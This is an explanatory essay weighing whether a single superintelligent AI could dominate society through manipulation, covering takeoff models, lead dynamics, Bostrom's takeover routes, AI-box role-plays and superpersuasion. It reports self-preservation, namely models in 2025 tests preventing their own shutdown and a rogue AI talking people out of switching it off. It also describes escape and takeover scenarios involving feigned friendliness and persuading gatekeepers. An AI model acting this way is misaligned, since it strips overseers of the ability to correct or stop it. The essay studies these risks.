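# Whether a single superintelligent AI would dominate human society by manipulating people

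## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. According to one argument about its dangers, an AI trained on most of what people have written would learn a great deal about how they think, what they fear and what persuades them, and it would learn faster than they do. At some point, perhaps suddenly, a single AI of this kind would become able to manipulate people far better than they can resist, and it would come to dominate society through them. It would not need weapons of its own, because the people it manipulated would already have them.

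The usual reply is that there will never be just one superintelligent AI. Several companies and countries build AI systems, with different data, methods and customers, and those systems will continue to differ in their abilities and aims. On this view, no single AI comes to dominate, because the other systems and the people who use them can notice what it tries and push back.

The first half of the argument is about sixty years old. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design still better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.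 Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote the passage, including its proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a question about who ends up in charge. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short paper published in a journal in 2006, used the term "singleton" for a world with one decision-maker at the top, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* asked whether a single AI project would get to dictate the future. Before the book came out, the economist Robin Hanson had disputed, in a long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. He repeated the criticism in his review of the book, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group. *Superintelligence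 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), the group's summary of the next chapter, noted that few people believed a single project would do so. It also included a dissent by the researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread through the world before a small group can use them to rule. Manipulation became central to the public debate later, mainly through the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said on American television that AIs "will be able to manipulate people", as Fortune (2023) reported.

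### Five premises

The argument contains at least five claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

Premise 1: One AI system gets far ahead of all the others.

Premise 2: That system becomes very good at manipulating people.

Premise 3: It has a reason to seek control.

Premise 4: Manipulation is enough to get control.

Premise 5: No comparable system stops it.

Christiano disputes Premise 1, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun disputes Premise 3. LeCun expects AIs to become smarter than people but denies that they will have human-like drives, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*. Hinton defends Premise 3, arguing that control helps with almost any other goal, according to MIT Sloan.

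Premises 1 and 5 are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other. A system could be far ahead and still fail because a dozen weaker systems, working with governments, were good enough to catch it. A system with close rivals could succeed because the rivals did nothing or joined in. People who make the reply in its common form deny Premise 1 and assume that Premise 5 is then false too, but that step needs its own argument.

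Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook. A brilliant con artist can take his victims' savings, but gaining control of the treasury and the army requires much more. If Premise 4 is false, an AI might still take control through hacking or economic power, but that would be a separate argument based on different evidence.

### Being ahead, and being in charge

Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. For Premise 2, this means that a superintelligence manipulates well by definition, and the open question is whether anything will meet the definition. The looser wording, "nearly every cognitive task", allows for a system that is superhuman at mathematics and engineering but only average at handling people. It also allows for an AI that becomes a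 master persuader long before it can design its own successor.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in capability large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. In the 2014 book, Bostrom required that the lead be enough for complete world domination. A holder may choose not to use such an advantage. Commenters on KatjaGrace's post disagreed about whether the United States had one in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought the country may have had one and was glad it did not act on it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have defeated it. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside the country would have found that hard.

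The holder of such an advantage might create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that no rival can displace. In Bostrom's definition, this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The concept covers much more than an AI dictator. A democratic world republic could qualify. So could a world in which all advanced individuals or cultures had come to hold the same basic values, because Bostrom was willing to count those values and everyone who holds them as one agency. He thought that some singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that it might be good, bad or neutral. The risk argument concerns only an AI singleton, which AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* describes as an AI with decisive and lasting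 power over all other AIs and all humans.

An outcome is unipolar if one agent holds most of the power, and multipolar if several comparable agents do. The terms come from the study of international relations, where "multipolar" strictly means more than two centres of power but sometimes covers two as well, according to an entry on the EA Forum (2021). The looser sense is more useful for AI, because two evenly matched superintelligences would be enough to contradict the claim that one would rule. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, apply both terms to superintelligences that shape the future, alone or through their dealings with one another. "Unipolar" is a weaker term than "singleton", because a unipolar power can still lose its position, as the United States could in the 1990s.

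Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. It is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years. Bostrom's older scheme uses different durations. *Superintelligence 6* describes his fast takeoff as taking minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A three-year takeoff is therefore slow by the first definition but moderate by Bostrom's. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also define the end of takeoff differently. For them, it ends once a system is acting on its own goals and can mount an attack or a defence, which may happen before it is superintelligent.

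Premise 1 depends on how long takeoff lasts relative to the lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. If the lead is six months, the follower stays close behind throughout a ten-year takeoff, but in a two-week takeoff the leader finishes before the follower starts.

### Persuasion, manipulation and power

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. A doctor who shows a smoker the survival figures is persuading him fairly. If she invents the figures, or waits until he is frightened and alone and then exploits his fear, she is manipulating him, even though her advice to quit is good.

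The distinction between manipulation and persuasion is hard to maintain in practice, partly because speakers switch between the two. Fortune quotes Hinton, in the same television interview, going straight from "manipulate" to saying that AIs would be very good at "convincing". Experiments add to the difficulty because most of what they can measure is persuasion. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to an AI, and then rate it again. Researchers report the effect in percentage points (pp), each equal to one point on that scale. If average agreement rises from 50 to 56, but stays at 50 among people who had no such conversation, the effect is 6 pp. That figure alone doesn't show whether the AI used good evidence or invented it.

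Power is the ability to bring about what one wants even when others resist. A shift of 6 percentage points in opinion is not power, though it could give the AI power if it decided an election and the winner owed the AI something. An AI can also gain power without manipulation, for example when an office hands its decisions to the AI because it makes them well. Premise 2 is about manipulation and the conclusion is about power, and only Premise 4 connects them.

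### How a language model comes to exist in many copies

The systems at issue today are mostly language models, which produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A neural network makes these predictions, and its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which set the strength of its connections. In 2023 Hinton estimated that the biggest chatbots had about 1 trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, but he thought the chatbots probably held much more knowledge.

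The developer sets the network's weights through training, which begins with an enormous amount of human text. At each step, the network assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and an algorithm then changes every weight slightly to make the correct piece more probable. The text is full of people who flatter, bargain, lie and console, so a network has to capture a good deal about how they do so to predict it well. The developer then trains the network on feedback. People, other models or automatic checks grade its answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers that get high grades more frequent. A person's grades reward what that person approves of, which overlaps with what is true and useful but is not identical to it.

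After training, a model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can start a copy, meaning one running instance of the model, or thousands of copies at once. Every copy begins with the same knowledge and dispositions. Hinton regards this as the big difference between digital and biological minds. He told the BBC that all the copies "can learn separately but share their knowledge instantly", as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever one of them had learned (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

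A given weight does the same job in every copy of a model, so during training a thousand copies can each read a different portion of the text, work out how the weights should change, and all adopt the average of those changes. Human brains can't do this because each is wired differently. But "instantly" is too strong for the chatbots people talk to, because their weights stay fixed in ordinary use. What one copy picks up in a conversation reaches the others only if someone stores it where they can read it, lets the copies exchange messages, or uses the conversation in later training.

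### What counts as "a single AI"

The phrase has at least three meanings, and the plausibility of the argument depends on which one is in play.

A "single" AI can mean one running copy of a program. Films picture it this way, but this is the least threatening reading, since one copy holds one conversation or does one task at a time. It might do great harm by manipulating a well-placed official, but it would struggle to manipulate a whole society.

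"A single AI" can also mean all copies of one model. This reading fits the scale of the claim, because a popular model talks to a very large number of people at once, with the same habits everywhere. But nothing guarantees that the copies work together. KatjaGrace argued in 2014 that the instances of an AI might together be more capable than all of humanity and still give the AI no decisive advantage, because different parties control them and it is "not a strategic unit". For example, one copy might draft a lawsuit while another drafts the defence. The lack of coordination is clearest with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run it, because its copies work for thousands of people who have no connection to one another.

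"A single AI" can also mean one company's various models, together with the computers they run on and the staff who direct them. A company plainly can act as a unit, but then people may be dominating society with AI as their instrument, and Premise 3 becomes a question about executives' motives. In his book, Bostrom asked about a single AI *project*, which fits this reading best, whereas Good had written about a machine. KatjaGrace pointed out that a company might sell versions of its AI to many organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. The company's AI would then be everywhere, but the agents in control would still be acting for much of society.

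A speaker can mistakenly shift from the second meaning to the first. The speaker establishes that one model has enormous reach, which is true of all its copies together, and then says that "it" has a plan, which so far makes sense only for one copy or for copies that coordinate.

### What it would mean for AIs to converge

The reply is also ambiguous, because separately trained systems could become alike in any of four respects without becoming alike in the others.

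AI systems could form the same picture of the world, because they all learn from the same world and largely from the same text. They could still have different goals, just as two chess masters can understand a position in the same way but want opposite outcomes. This similarity may even help the reply, since one system is less likely to get far ahead if they all understand people equally well.

Different AI models could make the same mistakes. Their errors are correlated if they get the same questions wrong, in the same direction, more often than expected by chance. This would seriously weaken the reply that AIs can check one another, even if no model had any ill will. An AI assigned to catch another's falsehoods would miss them if it shared the other's blind spots.

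Separate AI systems could come to hold the same values. Under Bostrom's broad definition, any number of agents who all want the same thing can form a singleton. A thousand separately trained AIs with the same values might leave people no better off than a single AI with those values would, so the prediction that there will be many systems does not answer the concern about a single one.

Last, they could act together, even if they are nothing alike. Firms in a cartel cooperate even though they have different owners and would willingly put one another out of business. Bostrom described how similar cooperation could spread across a whole world through a code of conduct that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents follow the code and can detect and punish cheating, the rest have a selfish reason to join.

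## Theory: how fast one system could pull ahead of the rest

The oldest argument for Premise 1, that one AI system gets far ahead of the rest, is Good's argument about machines that design better machines. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that each new machine must also design a better one, a step Good left implicit.

A chain of ever better machines does not necessarily produce an explosion. If each machine adds half as much as the one before it, the total never exceeds twice what the first machine added. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not, because improvements can become harder to find and the process can run short of something else it needs.

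In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the argument as a formula in which the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort put into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). At first people supply the effort. Later the system supplies more and more of it, eventually reaching what Bostrom called the "crossover", the point at which the system supplies most of the effort.

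The formula is nearly a definition, and it predicts nothing until someone specifies how effort and difficulty change as the system improves. Let A stand for capability, and suppose that effort grows in proportion to A^p and difficulty in proportion to A^q. Dividing one by the other gives

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = p − q

where dA/dt is the speed at which capability grows and k is a constant that sets the pace. Take a system that does twice as much research whenever its capability doubles, so that p is 1. If the remaining problems stay equally hard, q is 0, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If the problems become twice as hard with each doubling, r is 0 and capability rises by the same amount every month. For r to be 2, the problems would have to become half as hard with each doubling, or the research output would have to quadruple.

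When r is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something will stop the real process first, but the equation could still describe part of it well, and a lot could happen during that time.

### A follower three months behind

Premise 1 depends on the leader's capability relative to everyone else's. In an invented example, two projects move along the same curve, one three months behind the other. At month 0 the leader's capability is 1 and k is 1/12, so the leader is improving by about 8% a month. The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

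| Month | r = 1/2 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 4 |
| 11.9 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 31 |

For r = 2 the equation gives A = 12/(12 − t), where t is the month. At month 11 the leader has reached 12. The follower is where the leader was at month 8, which is 12/4 = 3, so the leader is 4 times ahead. At month 11.9 the leader has reached 120 and the follower only about 3.9. The lead grew this much in a few weeks without a breakthrough by the leader or a mistake by the follower.

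When r is below 1, the absolute gap between the two projects widens, but it shrinks towards zero relative to what both can do. In the table's first case, the absolute gap grows from 0.23 to 0.35 between months 0 and 11.

With r equal to 1, the ratio stays fixed at 2^(lead / doubling time). A four-month lead therefore makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. Steady exponential growth would thus produce a large ratio without an explosion if it were fast enough. How fast capability actually grows and how long real leads are have to be measured.

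The follower is three months behind in every cell of the table. If the leader hits a ceiling at month 11.9, the follower reaches it at month 14.9 and the ratio is back to 1. A leader with an enormous advantage thus has about three months to use it, unless it uses the advantage to stop the follower.

Ord adds that kA^r is only one possible form. If progress is proportional to A × log(A), capability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. The ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's would still grow without limit, because this requires only that the percentage growth rate keep rising as capability rises. Showing that a mathematical singularity is impossible therefore does not refute Premise 1.

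### What could hold r down

The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical that growth of this kind would last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that its proponents have offered too little evidence for such a large claim, and that experience in other fields counts against it. Researchers tend to solve the easy problems first, so later progress takes more work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that one slow part of the process can hold back the rest, that hardware has physical limits, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced modest gains in what programs can do.

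He is right that problems get harder, but the models that allow for an explosion already include this. Ord sets out the usual version, which comes from the economist Charles Jones. A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and L is the number of researchers. Progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0, because new ideas become harder to find.

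With a fixed human staff, growth in this model is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, the staff is the number of chips multiplied by A, the efficiency of the software. Substituting this for L changes the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the staff grows fast enough to compensate.

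Limited computing power is a harder objection to answer. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that once AI can do expert research at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Its 22 authors include Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. But these AI researchers would need to test their ideas, and the tests use chips too. Chan and colleagues concede that, on the limited data available, an explosion through software alone is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must, but small experiments sometimes predict well what will work at a large scale, and better researchers might learn to predict more from them.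 A developer could also buy more chips, but factories and data centres take years to build.

Experiments take time as well as chips. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that A cannot reach infinity on a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. If every generation needed a three-month run, a follower three months behind would be one generation behind. That might still be a disaster if each generation were a big enough improvement, but it is very different from the last column of the table. Developers have some ways to avoid this delay, such as repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

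AI may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary components, each of which adds to the total computing required. Suppose each accounts for half of that total and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that component, the total would only halve. The leader would have a spurt of growth, and the follower could have the same spurt later.

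### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent modelling concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI without needing more or better chips. The research group Forethought did much of this work in 2025. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled what would happen once AI could do all AI research. They simulated the feedback loop many times, drawing the unknown quantities from ranges they judged reasonable. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth in the same time.

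If these results hold, a lead of a few months would matter more. At three times the recent pace, a three-month lead would equal nine months of ordinary progress, and at ten times the pace it would equal two and a half years. However, the percentages are only as reliable as the input ranges, and the calculation starts from full automation, which is disputed.

Chan and colleagues reason similarly. They focus on the "returns to research effort", roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. This differs from the exponent r in the growth equation, although both have their turning point at 1. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, so with returns above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if returns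 stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Those are two large conditions, and the historical data behind the estimates are thin. Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on Forethought's results. The paper carries some weight because people inside the leading companies, who can see how their own research is going, signed it, although people who work on a technology may also overrate it.

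Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration now, without any growth in staff or computing power from outside. In their model, this requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1. The first is how much research effort improves software efficiency. They set this at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. The second is how much software efficiency improves capability, which they measure on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. They set this at about 6.5. The third is how much capability increases research effort. For the product to exceed 1, this number has to be larger than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

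One estimate of the actual figure compares two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the earlier model was released, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the loop falls short.

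It is less clear how far short the loop falls. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. In another survey they list, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. By the same calculation, that is only 2% to 4% a point, which would leave the loop several times too weak to sustain itself. The futurist Ramez Naam takes a similar view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, where he says the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year. If most of the gain came with the latest models, the current figure could be well above that average, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

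In a note for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not reached the threshold yet, but think newer systems are probably getting close. The papers are therefore compatible. One estimates the loop as it is today, with people still doing much of the work, and the other works out what would happen if people no longer did any.

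Christiano, who disputed Premise 1 in 2014, had long believed that takeoff would be fairly gradual, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He now expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research (Christiano, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). This does not make him a supporter of Premise 1 as it stands, because the danger he describes is a swarm of AI models escaping human control, which could happen without their developer being far ahead of others.

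### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether advances leak

So far, we have assumed that the follower moves along the leader's curve without learning anything from the leader. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this assumption at length on a shared blog in 2008.

Hanson thought AI would advance as most technologies do, through many small improvements from many places. A firm invents only a small part of what it uses. It buys or copies the rest, or hires people who know how to do it, and its rivals buy, copy and hire from it in turn. A project that tried to develop everything itself would fall behind projects that traded. Farming and industry both made the world economy grow far faster than before, but neither left a single village or factory in charge of it. On this view, AI progress could accelerate enormously, but it would do so across the whole industry.

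Yudkowsky replied that ploughs, printing presses and engines had done little to improve the brains of the people who invented them, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would become a better designer. Its improvements might also be useless to anyone else, because they would be specific to its own design. He thought a small difference could matter a great deal, as in the first nuclear reactor, where a slight adjustment changed the chain reaction from dying out to growing. A project that crossed a similar threshold slightly before the others might be too far ahead to catch by the time they noticed.

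The invented example can show what the two disagree about. Suppose r = 2 again, but the follower also closes a fifth of the remaining gap each month by copying. The leader's ratio then shrinks as long as the follower's own research improves its capability by less than 20% a month. Once that research adds more than 20%, which happens somewhere between months 7 and 10 in the example, the ratio grows again without limit. Copying at a constant rate can keep a slow race close, but it cannot keep up with growth that continues to accelerate. Hanson's conclusion would then hold only if copying sped up too, which is possible because a follower could use its own AIs to reproduce the leader's work.

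Hanson's picture fits the present better. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that the loop does not yet sustain itself, a project still needs chips, money and people from the rest of the world to make progress, and its rivals can get them too. But even now, a leader may be able to turn a better model into a longer lead because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, a successful AI firm can spend its revenue on more chips.

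Yudkowsky's picture becomes more plausible as AI takes over AI research. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. Rivals learn a lot from a product they can buy and test, but if the leader keeps its best model for internal use, they have to rely on former employees, theft or working it out for themselves.

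### Whether a large ratio is a decisive advantage

What a 31-fold lead would mean depends on what A measures. In the models based on Jones's equation, A measures efficiency, so the leader can do 31 times as much AI work as the follower on the same chips. Ord says such a model describes a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. A 31-fold lead in efficiency is like having 31 times as many researchers, not a researcher 31 times as clever, and nobody has a good scale for cleverness at that level.

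To dominate everyone else, the leader has to overcome the second-place project and all the others, together with the governments, armies and companies that use their systems. If capabilities can be added, a project 4 times as capable as each of ten rivals has only 40% of their combined capability. The ratio between first and second place does not show whether the rivals would combine.

Groups of people have often failed to get what they wanted from much weaker groups. Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and argues that it failed each time to get the political outcome it wanted. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact.

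These examples are good evidence of what states can achieve by means they are willing to use. India could take North Sentinel in an afternoon if it did not care what happened to the islanders, but it does care, and hardly anyone would gain much from taking the island. An AI that had a reason to seek control, as Premise 3 supposes, might not have the same restraints. Mateusz doubts that AI would let a country reliably impose its values on others without doing unacceptable moral harm, but he thinks this is consistent with an AI being able to take over or wreck civilisation.

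Chan and colleagues put more weight on the size of the gap. They argue that checks on power work only while no actor can think and act far more effectively than the others, and that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. The advantage could also extend to technology more broadly. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that could replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

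But the leader has to finish that development before its lead runs out. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because laboratory experiments and setting up supply chains for new materials take time. A three-month lead in software is long enough for an attack on computer networks, but it is probably too short to build a new kind of weapon in large numbers unless the leader can also make its rivals stop. Chan and colleagues also note that a rival that expects to lose everything has a motive to strike before the leader is ready.

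An advantage in AI research might not carry over to manipulation. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities, at least in the near term, because an AI improves fastest where it can check its results quickly, as in programming, mathematics and games. An AI can test a faster training algorithm overnight, but it may have to deal with a finance minister for months to learn whether it has won the minister's lasting trust. It could practise on simulated people in the meantime, but it would be relying on them to behave like real people. A project could therefore be 31 times ahead in AI research and have a much smaller lead, or none, in getting people to do what it wants.

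## Theory: from knowledge of people to power over them

Hinton's version of the argument starts from the fact that every large language model has already been trained on a great deal of what people have written about one another. It does not require one project to be 31 times ahead of its rivals in AI research.

### Hinton's argument, step by step

In a talk in May 2023, Hinton said AI models could learn to manipulate people "by reading all the novels that ever were and everything Machiavelli ever ...", according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He added that if models became much smarter than people, they would be so good at manipulation that their victims would not notice it.

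Language models have been trained on a lot of fiction and political history, and they can explain how a confidence trick works and write the letters for one. The claim that they would also be skilled at manipulating real people is an extrapolation. Predicting what a seducer says on page 200 of a novel takes knowledge of how seducers talk, but manipulating a particular woman takes knowledge of how she would respond to each of several things the model might say. Books rarely contain this, because each gives only one version of events. Machiavelli had all the political knowledge found in his books, but he lost his government post when the Medici returned to Florence in 1512 and never got a comparable one again.

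Copies of a model also pool what they learn. Hinton compares this to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and so notices patterns that a doctor with a thousand patients would miss. Pooling happens in training, but it is less clear whether it would build skill in manipulation. A chatbot seldom gets feedback on whether a user who typed "good point" went on to change his vote, whereas the doctor finds out which patients recovered.

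The third step concerns motive. A subgoal is something an agent pursues in order to reach another goal, such as getting to the airport in order to fly to Rome. Hinton expected an AI that could set its own subgoals to realise quickly that more control helps with almost everything else. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he imagined Vladimir Putin giving robots this ability. Ordinary AI agents now routinely break a task into parts for themselves. That they would go on to seek control is an inference, with a little evidence behind it. Some models that the group Palisade Research tested in 2025 prevented their own shutdown even when explicitly told not to, according to Anthropic's Jack Clark. *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) reports that Hinton expects a rogue AI to manipulate people by talking them out of switching it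 off.

Finally, a less intelligent party rarely controls a more intelligent one. Brown quotes Hinton as saying of the guardrails that researchers hope to build, "Smart things can outsmart us." People control chimpanzees, for example. A baby is an exception, since it can get its mother out of bed at night.

*Superintelligence 8*, another summary from the reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned how much the human case proves. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans enormously more powerful. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants are much cleverer than mice but do not rule them.

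### Manipulation as a route to takeover

Bostrom treats manipulation as one of several routes to control. His book describes six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Social manipulation would help it escape human control, win support and steer people's decisions. An AI would not have to begin with all six, because it can use one to gain the others. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* pointed out that an AI with enough social skill could get human researchers to improve its other abilities.

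Bostrom, however, counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. For social manipulation, this means outdoing every government, political party, advertising agency and intelligence service put together. Such an ability would plausibly be enough for a takeover, but it is unclear whether anything could have it. An AI that was only as good as the best human recruiter of spies would fall far short, so it would need some other advantage to take over, such as thousands of copies or skill at hacking.

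In Bostrom's outline of a takeover, the AI improves itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and only later acts openly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A single AI escapes from its developer's computers, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease. They do not claim to know that events would go this way. They compare humanity to a chess player who faces the program Stockfish and can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves.

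The comparison assumes that the stronger player starts with all its pieces. A chess program that started without half of them could lose to a mediocre player, and an AI that can only talk may be in a similar position. The AI in the book does much more than talk, so the story supports the idea of a takeover better than it supports Premise 4, that manipulation is enough.

### The AI-box role-plays

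Yudkowsky had earlier tried to find out what an AI could achieve by talk alone. Some people proposed keeping a dangerous AI on a sealed computer, or "box", from which it could communicate only by text with a human gatekeeper. He thought a superhuman AI would persuade the gatekeeper to release it. They said they could not imagine anything it might say that would change their minds, so in 2002 he offered to play the AI himself.

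Yudkowsky talked with each gatekeeper in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If he was still in the box at the end, he owed the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. According to the rules Yudkowsky wrote afterwards, the AI player could not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words did not count. The gatekeeper could resist however he liked, including by simply refusing, as long as he kept talking. Both gatekeepers let him out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for much higher stakes, won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

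Nobody else knows how he won, because the rules forbid the players to reveal anything but the result unless both agree. His reason was that sceptics who read the winning argument would each insist that it would not have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from judging whether the argument would work outside a game. A gatekeeper in a role-play has nothing to fear from letting the AI out, and the AI player decides much of what is true in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to have provided one, and the gatekeeper has to accept that it works. A real gatekeeper could end the conversation and send the cure to a laboratory for testing.

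The players also selected themselves. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who favoured boxing an AI and said they could not imagine how it would persuade them. These people were interested enough in a hypothetical AI to spend an evening arguing with one, though they also sound stubborn. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had meant to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Tuxedage, who played the AI in later games, won one, then accepted the two highest bidders as opponents and lost to both. One of these games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words, with stakes of $300 to play and $750 if Tuxedage won.

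Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They count against the claim that no one could persuade a determined gatekeeper, since an ordinary human apparently did so in three of five attempts. But they give almost no idea of how often an AI would succeed against a trained guard with colleagues. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI has to convince a committee, but said he did not have time to run it.

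### The dispute over superpersuasion

"Superpersuasion" means the ability to persuade much better than any human can, and people argue about it partly because they disagree about how much better.

People who believe a superintelligent AI would dominate society through manipulation start from history. Lenin and Hitler were marginal figures for years, with little besides words and organisation, and each ended up in charge of a state. No such persuader wins everyone over, but different people fall for different persuaders. Believers conclude that an AI that could imitate all these persuaders and choose the right one for each listener would succeed with more people than any of them did.

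An AI's persuasion would not have to be spectacular to win it many helpers. Suppose 200 million people talk to an AI and it can get one in a thousand of them to do it a serious favour. It would then have 200,000 helpers. A politician would have to win that many largely with the same speeches, while the AI could hold a different conversation with each person.

Sceptics reply that persuading anyone of anything is not a coherent ability. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not construct ten words that would make him kill himself. The effect of words depends on what the listener already wants. It is easy to sell a car to a man who came in to buy one and close to impossible if he does not want a car. Rasputin had great influence over the last tsar and his wife largely because they believed he could heal their son.

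Many believers accept this and say they never meant that an AI could persuade anyone of anything. Some also count bribery and blackmail as superpersuasion. This broader definition makes the ability much more plausible, but an AI would then need more than eloquence. It would have to obtain money to bribe people and secrets to blackmail them.

People also respond differently depending on whom they are talking to. A man may send his mother flowers because she would be hurt if he forgot, but he can close a chatbot without worrying about hurting it. Salesmen and employers also have more than words to offer, such as a test drive or a salary. This objection is weaker online, where an AI can pretend to be a person, and weaker still for an AI that has given someone good advice for two years, because it may have earned more trust than most salesmen do. But people adapt. Many internet users have learned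 to recognise AI-written text and ignore it, and a trick that fools the first million people may fail on the next million because they have read about it.

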